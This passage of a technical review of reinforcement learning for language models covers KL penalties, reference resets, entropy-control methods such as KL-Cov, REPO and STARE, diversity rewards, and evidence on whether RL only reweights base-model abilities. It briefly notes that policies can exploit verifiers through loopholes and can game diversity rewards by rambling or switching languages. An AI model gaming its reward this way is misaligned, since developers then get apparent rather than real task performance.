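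### Staying close without a penalty

RL may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even when the objective doesn't require it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks.

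As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on the old ones barely changed. The SFT models made similar gains only by losing older abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Forgetting closely followed the forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

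Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training. A policy that learns from its own responses mostly changes how often it gives responses it could already produce, whereas SFT can pull it towards text it would never have written. They tested this explanation by comparing four training methods on the chemistry task. The two on-policy methods moved the model much less than the two that used fixed data, whether or not the method also trained on wrong answers.

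They also prove that policy gradient training converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always succeed. In the geometry example with A and B correct, this would be the 74/26 split. But the proof idealises training as a series of complete projections onto the set of successful policies. With small gradient steps, A gains on B, as shown earlier. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused less forgetting than RL, so RL hadn't found the closest solution there either.

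A model can remember old skills but lose many of its ways of using them. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' results on Spider, GRPO without a KL penalty raised single-answer accuracy from 71.0% to 73.0%, while pass@16 fell by almost 13 points. Someone measuring only single-answer accuracy would have found no forgetting.

### What the penalty costs

Holding a policy close to its reference model also limits what it can learn. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a small transformer that finds paths through a network of 100 points. Most pairs of points have several valid paths between them, so the researchers could count how many different correct paths the model produced in 100 attempts.

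Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but kept losing variety afterwards, until it produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs also began to fall. With a penalty, it kept many paths but never reached full training accuracy. Stronger penalties preserved more paths and lowered training accuracy further.

Wang and colleagues prove that, once the model makes no mistakes on the training pairs, further training without a KL penalty can't be expected to make its choices more even. In their algorithm, every correct path earns a positive reward with no average subtracted. Each path the model samples therefore becomes more likely to be sampled again, which favours the paths that were sampled early by chance. GRPO would produce no gradient from a group of correct paths, so the loss of variety at this stage may not occur with GRPO.

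They also prove that the penalty can hold back a model that starts from a poor reference. In the geometry example, suppose only route C is correct and β = 0.1. If the reference model takes C 5% of the time, the best policy takes it 99.9% of the time. If the reference model takes C only once in a million attempts, the best policy takes it 2% of the time, because the penalty for favouring such an unlikely route outweighs the reward. Halving β to 0.05 would raise that share to 99.8%, but would also give less protection to any correct method with a slightly lower reward.

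### Leaving the penalty out or resetting the reference

Such limits are one reason to drop the penalty. DAPO drops it entirely, and Li, Zhou and colleagues omit it on hard prompts so the policy is free to explore. In their SQL experiments, the model did no better than DAPO when the reverse KL coefficient was above 0.02.

RLVR also has less need for the penalty's original function, which was to limit over-optimisation of a learned reward model. Such a model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert considers some over-optimisation of it unavoidable. A program that compares an answer with the correct one is harder to exploit, although a policy may still find loopholes. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because training no longer requires running the reference model on every rollout.

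One intermediate option is KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to selected tokens. Another is to reset the reference model during training to a recent copy of the policy. Lambert notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier RL checkpoint.

A reset removes the charge for everything the policy has changed so far. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, the effect is easy to calculate. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and each later round multiplies the result by the same factor again. After $n$ rounds,

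$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{n r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the policy that a single run with a penalty of $\beta/n$ would favour. Resetting therefore weakens the penalty in stages, while still limiting how far the policy can move in each one.

In the example where the reference model takes the only correct route once in a million attempts, the first round at β = 0.1 raises that route's probability to 2%, and the second raises it to 99.8%. Resets can therefore help a policy move far from a weak starting point, and some of the long training runs that researchers cite as evidence of new abilities use them. But if A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.9, A becomes 7.6 times as likely as B after one round, 21 times after two, and 62,000 times after ten.

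Resetting the reference model can also make accidental losses permanent. Suppose A and B earn equal rewards, but drift during training has moved the ratio of their probabilities from 2.8 to 6.5. A penalty against the original reference model would still pull the policy weakly back towards 2.8. After a reset, the penalty pulls it towards 6.5 instead and resists any later recovery of B.

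## Do entropy bonuses and other exploration methods work?

Entropy bonuses and other exploration methods can stop entropy from collapsing, and several have raised accuracy by a few points. A bonus of fixed strength rarely helps, because a weak one changes little and a strong one fills responses with noise. Methods that act on selected tokens, or that adjust to the current entropy, work better. But few studies have checked whether the extra entropy produces distinct correct solutions. One of the best results came from careful training with no exploration method.

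### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus adds the policy's average token entropy $H(\pi)$ to the training objective $J$:

$$J_{\text{bonus}} = J + \alpha\, H(\pi)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains by staying uncertain. The idea comes from classical RL, where an agent that settles too early on one action may never discover a better one. Cui and colleagues trace this concern back to work by Williams and Peng in 1991. Entropy later became part of the goal itself in maximum-entropy RL, which includes Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives its objective as

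$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later steps count for less. An agent with this objective also gains by reaching situations that leave it many options. The bonus in language model training is usually simpler and only flattens the distribution at the positions the policy has already reached.

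Cui and colleagues tried four fixed coefficients for the entropy bonus. Entropy barely changed at 0.0001 and 0.001, and exploded at 0.01. It stayed stable at 0.005, but accuracy was no better than in their other runs. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also saw entropy explode when they added a plain entropy term to GRPO.

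The useful range is so narrow partly because the vocabulary is large. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, entropy equals $\log V$ minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model picks tokens uniformly at random. With a bonus coefficient of $\alpha$, the best policy at a single position is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the expected reward after each token.

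Suppose one token leads to an expected reward 0.1 higher than any other. The table shows how often the best policy picks it.

| α | 10 possible tokens | 100,000 possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | over 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.15% |

Doubling the coefficient makes the policy slightly less reliable when there are ten options, but with 100,000 it can turn a nearly certain choice into noise, because the many bad tokens together outweigh the good one. The reward gap of 0.1 is made up, and real positions vary widely, so a single coefficient can be too weak to matter at one position and strong enough to ruin the text at another.

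An entropy bonus also rewards spreading probability over nonsensical tokens. If a policy moves 1% of its probability from a token it was certain to choose to one sensible alternative, entropy rises by 0.056 nats. If it spreads the same 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens, entropy rises by 0.17 nats. At that rate, a 1,000-token response would contain about ten random tokens.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) finds that entropy regularisation has a large bias in language model training. To address this, it proposes computing the bonus over a restricted set of tokens and adjusting the coefficient automatically. Using a smaller set also reduces computation, according to the review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Computing the exact entropy requires the scores of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which take up a lot of memory.

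### Adaptive coefficients

An adaptive coefficient strengthens or weakens the bonus according to the current entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes a version that updates the coefficient during training and applies the bonus only while entropy is below a chosen threshold.

*Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) argues that an adaptive coefficient makes entropy bonuses effective. The adaptive coefficient does seem to solve the stability problem, but its benefit to accuracy is less clear. In the first of these studies, holding entropy near its starting value barely improved on ordinary GRPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* finds strong published results both with and without entropy bonuses, and concludes that their importance depends heavily on context. It also argues that which tokens receive the bonus matters as much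 as the bonus's size.

### Raising the upper clipping bound

*DAPO* (2025) changes the clipping instead of the reward. It raises only the upper bound on the probability ratio, from 1.2 to 1.28, so that rare tokens in successful responses can gain probability faster. If each batch multiplied a token's probability by the upper bound, a token at 0.01 would need 22 batches to reach 0.5 under the usual bound and 16 under DAPO's.

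DAPO also discards prompts on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, so comparing it with plain GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the clipping change. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, adopted both changes and found that the raised clipping bound helped retain entropy.

The higher bound has no effect when training takes only one gradient step per batch. With several steps, its effect on entropy is hard to predict. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy rise uncontrollably under DAPO in some experiments, including when they trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model on AppWorld. A bound fixed at 1.28 keeps pushing entropy upwards even when entropy is already high.

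### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit updates on the few tokens that lower entropy most. To find these tokens, Cui and colleagues multiply the deviation of a token's log-probability from the batch average by the deviation of its advantage, the same product they used to study the covariance. The product is large and positive for a probable token in a successful response and for an improbable token in a failed one. Training on either kind concentrates the distribution further.

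Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those whose product lies between 1 and 5, and removes them from the gradient. KL-Cov keeps every token in the gradient but penalizes those with the largest products (0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one). The penalty grows with the policy's distance from the one that generated the current rollouts, so it slows the change in each batch without tying the policy to its original state.

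The main comparison trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, with eight rollouts for each of 256 prompts and eight updates per batch. These are the results at 32 billion parameters, with the last column averaging seven benchmarks:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with raised upper bound | 35.6% | 22.3% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
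| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 84.6% | 52.2% |

Raising the bound improved accuracy a great deal on AIME 2024 but lowered it by seven points on MATH500, so the average gain was only 1.4 points. Cui and colleagues say that with the raised bound, entropy became unstable later in training and accuracy declined. KL-Cov raised both AIME scores by about 15 points, or four to five problems per exam, without lowering accuracy on MATH500.

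The methods helped the 7-billion-parameter model less than the larger one. GRPO averaged 38.6%, the raised bound 38.8%, Clip-Cov 40.4% and KL-Cov 40.6%. On AIME 2024, the raised bound scored 18.1%, below GRPO's 21.2%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because pretraining had given it more potential to explore.

Neither method guarantees stable training. Yu and colleagues compared six objectives, and their Clip-Cov run at 7 billion parameters broke down.

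### REPO and ADAPO

REPO, which Petrenko and colleagues introduced, changes each token's advantage according to how probable the token was:

$$A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta L$$

Here $L$ is the token's log-probability minus the average for that position. It is negative for an improbable token, so a positive $\beta$ raises that token's advantage.

In the geometry example with A and B correct, ordinary training makes B slightly less likely even though it earns full reward. With β = 0.05, REPO lowers A's advantage from 0.05 to 0.031 and raises B's from 0.05 to 0.082, so B's probability rises by 0.0006η. But REPO also softens the penalty on the wrong route, C, from −0.95 to −0.84. The adjustment depends only on how rare a route is, so it helps rare mistakes as well as rare successes.

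One version, REPO-D, is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus, but it needs only the probability of the sampled token and so uses no extra memory. The version in the main experiments, REPO-R, makes the adjustment proportional to the size of the advantage. As a result, training raises the probability of rare tokens more in successful responses and lowers it less in failed ones. A controller doubles the adjustment whenever entropy is below its initial level and halves it whenever entropy is above that level. If entropy stays too high, the adjustment changes sign and lowers entropy.

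ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping bound in a similar way. The bound starts at 1.28 and can move between 1.2 and 1.32. After each iteration, its distance from 1 grows by 5% if entropy is below its initial level and shrinks by 5% if entropy is above that level.

Petrenko and colleagues tested both methods on AIME problems and on AppWorld, where they used only 90 training tasks. REPO-R, the entropy-preserving variant of GRPO that did well in the earlier experiment on learning a second task, scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO scored higher than DAPO. Both also kept entropy steady.

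The highest AppWorld scores in the paper came from strictly on-policy training with RLOO, which used neither method. After Petrenko and colleagues switched to float16, the best RLOO checkpoint of Qwen-3-32B solved 79% of the 168 standard test tasks and 71% of the 417 harder ones. These were the best AppWorld results on record when they submitted the paper.

This result suggests that REPO and ADAPO partly compensate for problems that reused rollouts and rounding create. But strict on-policy training is slower because generating rollouts and updating the policy can't overlap. For large systems that depend on this overlap, controlling entropy may slow training less than avoiding the cause of its fall.

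### STARE

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a very small change to GRPO. In each batch, it takes the tokens from responses with a positive advantage and finds the 10% to which the policy gave the lowest probability. It multiplies the advantage of those tokens by 1.1, but only while average entropy is below a target of 0.3 nats.

Such a small multiplier can matter because the effects of individual tokens on entropy nearly cancel out. Luo and colleagues prove that the expected effect on entropy would be zero if advantages were independent of the tokens in a response. Most tokens in a long response have little to do with whether it succeeds, so the net downward effect on entropy is weak.

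Their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Without the entropy target, a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and 2 made it diverge. These runs also explored too much, which harmed training. With the target, every multiplier from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy close to 0.3 nats.

The fairest baseline is a version of GRPO that Luo and colleagues trained themselves, with no KL penalty and with DAPO's filtering of prompts. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was:

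| Starting model | GRPO baseline | STARE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with tools | 53.9% | 59.4% |

At 7 billion parameters, the baseline's entropy approached zero in the first 1,000 steps, and its accuracy on AIME stopped improving at about the same point. STARE was still improving at step 5,000, and its pass@32 was higher than the baseline's throughout training.

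STARE's lead over other exploration methods is less certain, because Luo and colleagues took many of the competing scores from earlier papers. For 7-billion-parameter models, they list average scores of 47.2% for DAPO and 46.4% for KL-Cov. Their own GRPO baseline beat both, so differences in data and training settings must account for part of STARE's lead.

### One practitioner's runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a log of experiments on one or a few GPUs, describes the results of using several of these methods with a small training budget. One series of experiments, which went through five versions, trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

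In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Rollouts for the same question became alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled, although there was no obvious sign of a problem. The second and third versions added an entropy bonus. Depending on the coefficient, entropy either collapsed anyway or rose until the text became incoherent, and Verma found no coefficient that worked for a whole run.

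The fourth version raised the upper clipping bound to 1.28. Entropy stayed healthy for a few hundred steps and then collapsed as before. Verma considers this delayed collapse more dangerous than an obvious failure, because a short test would have suggested that the problem was solved.

The fifth version kept the raised bound, dropped the bonus and added Clip-Cov. Entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts, seemed to settle at about 0.73, then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. A comparison run without Clip-Cov also kept its entropy up, but its accuracy zigzagged. Verma calls that run's entropy "alive but undirected" and concludes that entropy alone is not enough. Even with Clip-Cov, a later run ended with response length collapsing.

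The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the evidence on entropy. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, so the reported gains of 8.4 and 5.6 points on two datasets between steps 500 and 750 amount to three and two questions. On 500 questions, the best TriviaQA score dropped from 66.7% to 55.6%. Two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset then gave the same model overall scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book does not resolve the conflict. The Clip-Cov version ranked first in both evaluations.

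### Rewards for rare answers and for pass@k

Other methods change which responses earn reward. One approach that Petrenko and colleagues describe adds a reward based on how a solution's probability ranks within its batch, so that unlikely correct solutions can earn more. In the geometry example, a response using route B would earn more than one using route A. Unlike a general entropy bonus, a reward restricted to correct responses doesn't reward rare mistakes. But a response may be unlikely because of its odd phrasing, so the extra reward doesn't always go to a rare method.

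Developers can also train directly for pass@k. If each response succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

On any one prompt, the pass@k gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for ordinary accuracy, but it weights prompts differently. With $k = 8$, a problem that the policy solves half the time has a weight of 0.06, while one it solves 3% of the time has a weight of 6.5. Training for pass@k therefore puts most of the weight on hard problems and very little on easy ones.

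This protects variety only indirectly. The policy has less time to narrow its range of answers on problems it already solves, but eight correct answers that all use route A score the same on pass@8 as a mixture of routes A and B. The reward favours the mixture only if it depends on whether the correct answers differ.

### Rewards for diversity

Some rewards depend on how answers differ, but a model can easily exploit a reward for difference alone by switching languages, rambling or producing nonsense. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reviews several ways of combining diversity with quality. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so a worthless response gets a low reward however unusual it is. DivPO applies DPO to responses that are varied and above a quality threshold.

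The paper's own method, MoDA, gives the model a numbered role in the system prompt, such as "You are role 3". For each request, the model writes one response in each of six roles. An embedding model measures how far each response is from its nearest neighbour in the group, and a greater distance earns more reward. Only responses above a quality threshold can earn this reward, and the threshold is based on the scores of five responses by the original model. MoDA also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting.

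In 100 sampled responses to the request "Name a shade of blue", Qwen3-8B named about 18 different shades before MoDA training and 40 after it. On broader open-ended tasks, MoDA scored 0.482 for semantic diversity, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. The shade count is stronger evidence than the semantic score, because MoDA training directly rewarded distance between embeddings, which is almost the same thing the semantic score measures.

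MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 10.3 points over the original model. The model therefore gained variety without losing ability, although MoDA also rewarded quality directly, which could explain the improvement. Users get the added variety by assigning the model different roles. Without a role, the model is meant to behave as usual and give its best single answer.

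### Changing the starting model or the data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also make a policy's outputs more varied before RL begins. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) choose SFT data for this purpose in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*. They select 50,000 correct mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 that have fairly low probability under the base model. The full method, OXA, also lowers the probability of 50,000 wrong solutions that are likely under the base model.

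They compared this with SFT on 50,000 randomly chosen solutions from the same source, then applied the same RL to both models. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, where $k$ is 128 on five and 64 on the other.

| Preparation | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random solutions | 20.2% | 22.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% |
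| OXA | 25.6% | 29.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

RL raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@k in both cases, so OXA did not stop RL from narrowing the model. OXA's advantage came from giving RL a better starting point, and it persisted through RL. Most of the gain came from learning improbable correct solutions, while suppressing wrong ones added little to accuracy. The selection also favoured longer solutions, so the comparison with random data doesn't isolate the effect of improbability.

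At 7 billion parameters, training on improbable correct solutions alone raised pass@1 before RL from 35.7% to 38.8%, and pass@k from 76.6% to 80.6%.

Developers can also mix other data into RL itself. This matters most when they have few examples, because a policy that trains repeatedly on the same few prompts loses entropy especially fast. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* trained models on 32 examples from medicine, physics or programming and added 384 common-sense questions. The extra questions alone raised average accuracy in medicine by only 0.1–0.3 points across three models, but raised it by 1.2–2.1 points in programming.

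The full HEAL method adds a second reward, based on how entropy rises and falls over the course of a response. A response earns an extra point if this pattern is closer to one from the common-sense questions than to any from its own field. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 44.7% in medicine, the same as after training on 1,000 medical examples. But Llama-3.2-3B reached only 46.4%, compared with 63.9% after training on 1,000 examples, so the method didn't always make up for missing data.

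The extra point doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer with the favoured pattern gets the same reward as a correct answer without it. This can encourage variation unrelated to solving the problem.

### Random variation and distinct solutions

Most of these methods change probabilities, which can make a policy less certain without leading it to another correct solution. An entropy bonus, a raised clipping bound, REPO and STARE all help improbable tokens gain or keep probability, whether those tokens begin a new solution or reword an old one. In the geometry example, a policy could restore its token entropy by explaining route A in many different ways. Taricco likewise warns that high token entropy doesn't necessarily mean useful exploration.

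Luo and colleagues report that STARE often amplifies words such as "but", "instead" and "verification", which can mark a change of direction in the reasoning. This makes it more plausible that STARE encourages the model to try different approaches, but a response can change direction several times and still end up using the model's usual approach.

The main results for KL-Cov, Clip-Cov, REPO and ADAPO measure entropy and single-answer accuracy. STARE and OXA also report pass@k results showing that their models can solve more problems when given many attempts. A model can achieve this with only one method per problem, so pass@k doesn't count distinct solutions either.

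Semantic entropy may not measure variety in solution methods. Cao and colleagues use it to order their training problems from easy to hard, and they count two mathematics responses as equivalent if they reach the same final answer. Correct responses that take different routes therefore count as identical, and only wrong answers add variety. Their method also applies a KL penalty to tokens with low entropy, with a stronger penalty on those with high covariance.

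Yu and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing six objectives and counting solution strategies. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO preserved no more strategies than GRPO. KL-Cov preserved slightly more, but differences this small could be due to chance.

Methods that reward distinct answers have produced larger effects. Sinha and colleagues' frequency-adjusted rewards more than doubled the coverage of valid answers on their puzzles, and MoDA more than doubled the number of shades of blue. Distinct answers were easy to identify in both cases. For long mathematical solutions, researchers usually have to rely on embeddings or another language model, and either can count a reworded solution as a new method.

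## What is the evidence that RL only reweights what the base model can do?

In most closely studied RL runs, the trained model solves few problems that its starting model can't also solve when given hundreds or thousands of attempts. This is good evidence that reweighting explains most of the gain in those runs. It doesn't show that RL can only reweight, and some of the other arguments for that claim are weaker than they look.

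### What "already present" means

Softmax practically never outputs an exact zero, so the base model gives every correct solution some probability. In that sense, RL never produces anything new. The claim that RL only reweights what the base model can do is therefore testable only for a stated number of samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, call a question accessible to a model if the chance of a correct response exceeds a chosen threshold. In practice, they draw a fixed number of responses and check whether at least one is correct.

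The number of responses sampled from the base model can determine whether a study concludes that RL only reweights what the model can already do. Route C in the geometry example has a probability of 0.005, so it rarely appears in a batch of 8 responses, but it appears in 72% of batches of 256 and 99% of batches of 1,024. Many studies also use top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each position keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A response that needs one of the discarded tokens can't appear, however many responses are sampled.

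"RL only reweights" can mean that the trained model solves no new problems, that it takes no new steps within its solutions, or that it gains no new skills that carry over to other problems. Some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose a solution depends on 30 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It gets all 30 right about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises each probability to 95%, the trained model gets all 30 right 21% of the time. The problem is now solvable in practice, though the base model already took every step often. A trained model could also solve the same problems as before with steps that the base model never took. New skills are the hardest to count, and researchers mostly infer that there are none from the results on problems and steps.

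### The crossover in pass@k

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the pass@k curves of RL-trained models with those of the models they started from. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with GRPO on two standard problem sets. They used six benchmarks, with $k$ up to 128 on most and 1,024 on the small competition sets. They also tested two models known for strong AIME results, two programming models and a model that solves mathematics problems containing images.

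The RL-trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but their base models solved more once the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model led by nearly 30 points at small $k$, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

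In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same source.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
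| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four. The crossover is also less universal than the paper suggests. In a related comparison on MATH500, the models trained with all six RL algorithms solved one to six more of the 500 problems at pass@256 than the base model did.

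The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models did not. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, 19 of which the starting model had also solved.

An argument from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern: RL succeeds only if the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability, because a policy can't reinforce a success it never samples.

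Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's responses, doesn't have this limit. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike current RLVR, can add new reasoning patterns. But DeepSeek-R1 had gone through extensive RL, so the comparison doesn't show where that model's patterns came from.

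### Problems gained and lost

An average score can hide which problems a model has started or stopped solving, so Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. They drew 1,024 to 16,384 responses per question in most comparisons and 256 for OLMo-2. Most of the starting models had already gone through some finetuning, so for those models the results show what RL added to a finetuned model rather than a base model.

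| RL-trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a question about once in 8,000 attempts will succeed in some batches and fail in others. But chance should produce gains and losses about equally often. The imbalance for the two ProRL models is far too large to be chance, while 16 gains against 23 losses and 83 against 104 could easily be.

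ProRL was trained with RL for an unusually long time, and its developers present it as evidence of new abilities. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, its first-attempt accuracy was 96%, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model 40%. ProRL kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested, so the claim that RL-trained models solve no new problems is false if taken literally.

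Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or DAPO. On Minerva, the base model's pass@256 was 63%. SFT raised it to 67% and DAPO lowered it to 55%, although DAPO did better on a single attempt. SFT trains the model on written solutions, while DAPO trains it only on its own attempts, so the model didn't get the same information from both methods.

More recent results also vary. Verma trained Qwen3-14B and saw pass@1 rise by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the crossover may depend on a single problem. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge.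 The starting coverage supports that claim for most problems, but the rise in coverage is weak evidence against it for the rest.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A response can reach the right answer by luck, and this matters more as $k$ grows. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 128 attempts 12% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Even if only one response in ten were a random guess, guessing would solve about 10% of the problems at $k = 1{,}024$. Base models probably guess better than this, since they can rule out implausible answers.

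Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. They also removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the other 18 looked much the same.

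Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion by checking far more responses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. Since people couldn't read so many solutions, a separate 8-billion-parameter language model judged each one several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RL.

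The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

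The judge's mistakes could bias this result in either direction. Accepting flawed reasoning would mostly help the base model, which reaches a larger share of its right answers that way, so RL's lead would look smaller than it is. A more serious risk is that the judge rejected valid but terse solutions. This would make the lead look larger, because Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and a base model often skips steps. They checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, but didn't measure how often it rejected valid solutions from each model.

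They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning. Let $q$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that sound and flawed reasoning reach the right answer. The average reward is $qa + (1-q)b$, so a response with sound reasoning beats the average by

$$a - \big[qa + (1-q)b\big] = (1-q)(a-b),$$

which is positive whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often. This explains how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. It doesn't show that the reasoning is new, because if $q$ is zero there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. The theorem describes reweighting, and only the experiment counts against it.

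The objection about lucky answers therefore holds for AIME at large $k$, where ordinary pass@k is a poor measure of what a base model can do. But it doesn't explain the crossover elsewhere. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, though the starting models in that case had already had some finetuning.

### Evidence from individual steps

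Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model was likely to write the RL model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means the model assigns the text a high probability. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity was as low on the RL model's responses as on its own more likely responses.

Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can barely reflect a rare but decisive choice. In a 1,000-token response, giving one token a probability of 0.004 instead of 1 raises perplexity by about half a percent but makes the whole response 250 times less likely.

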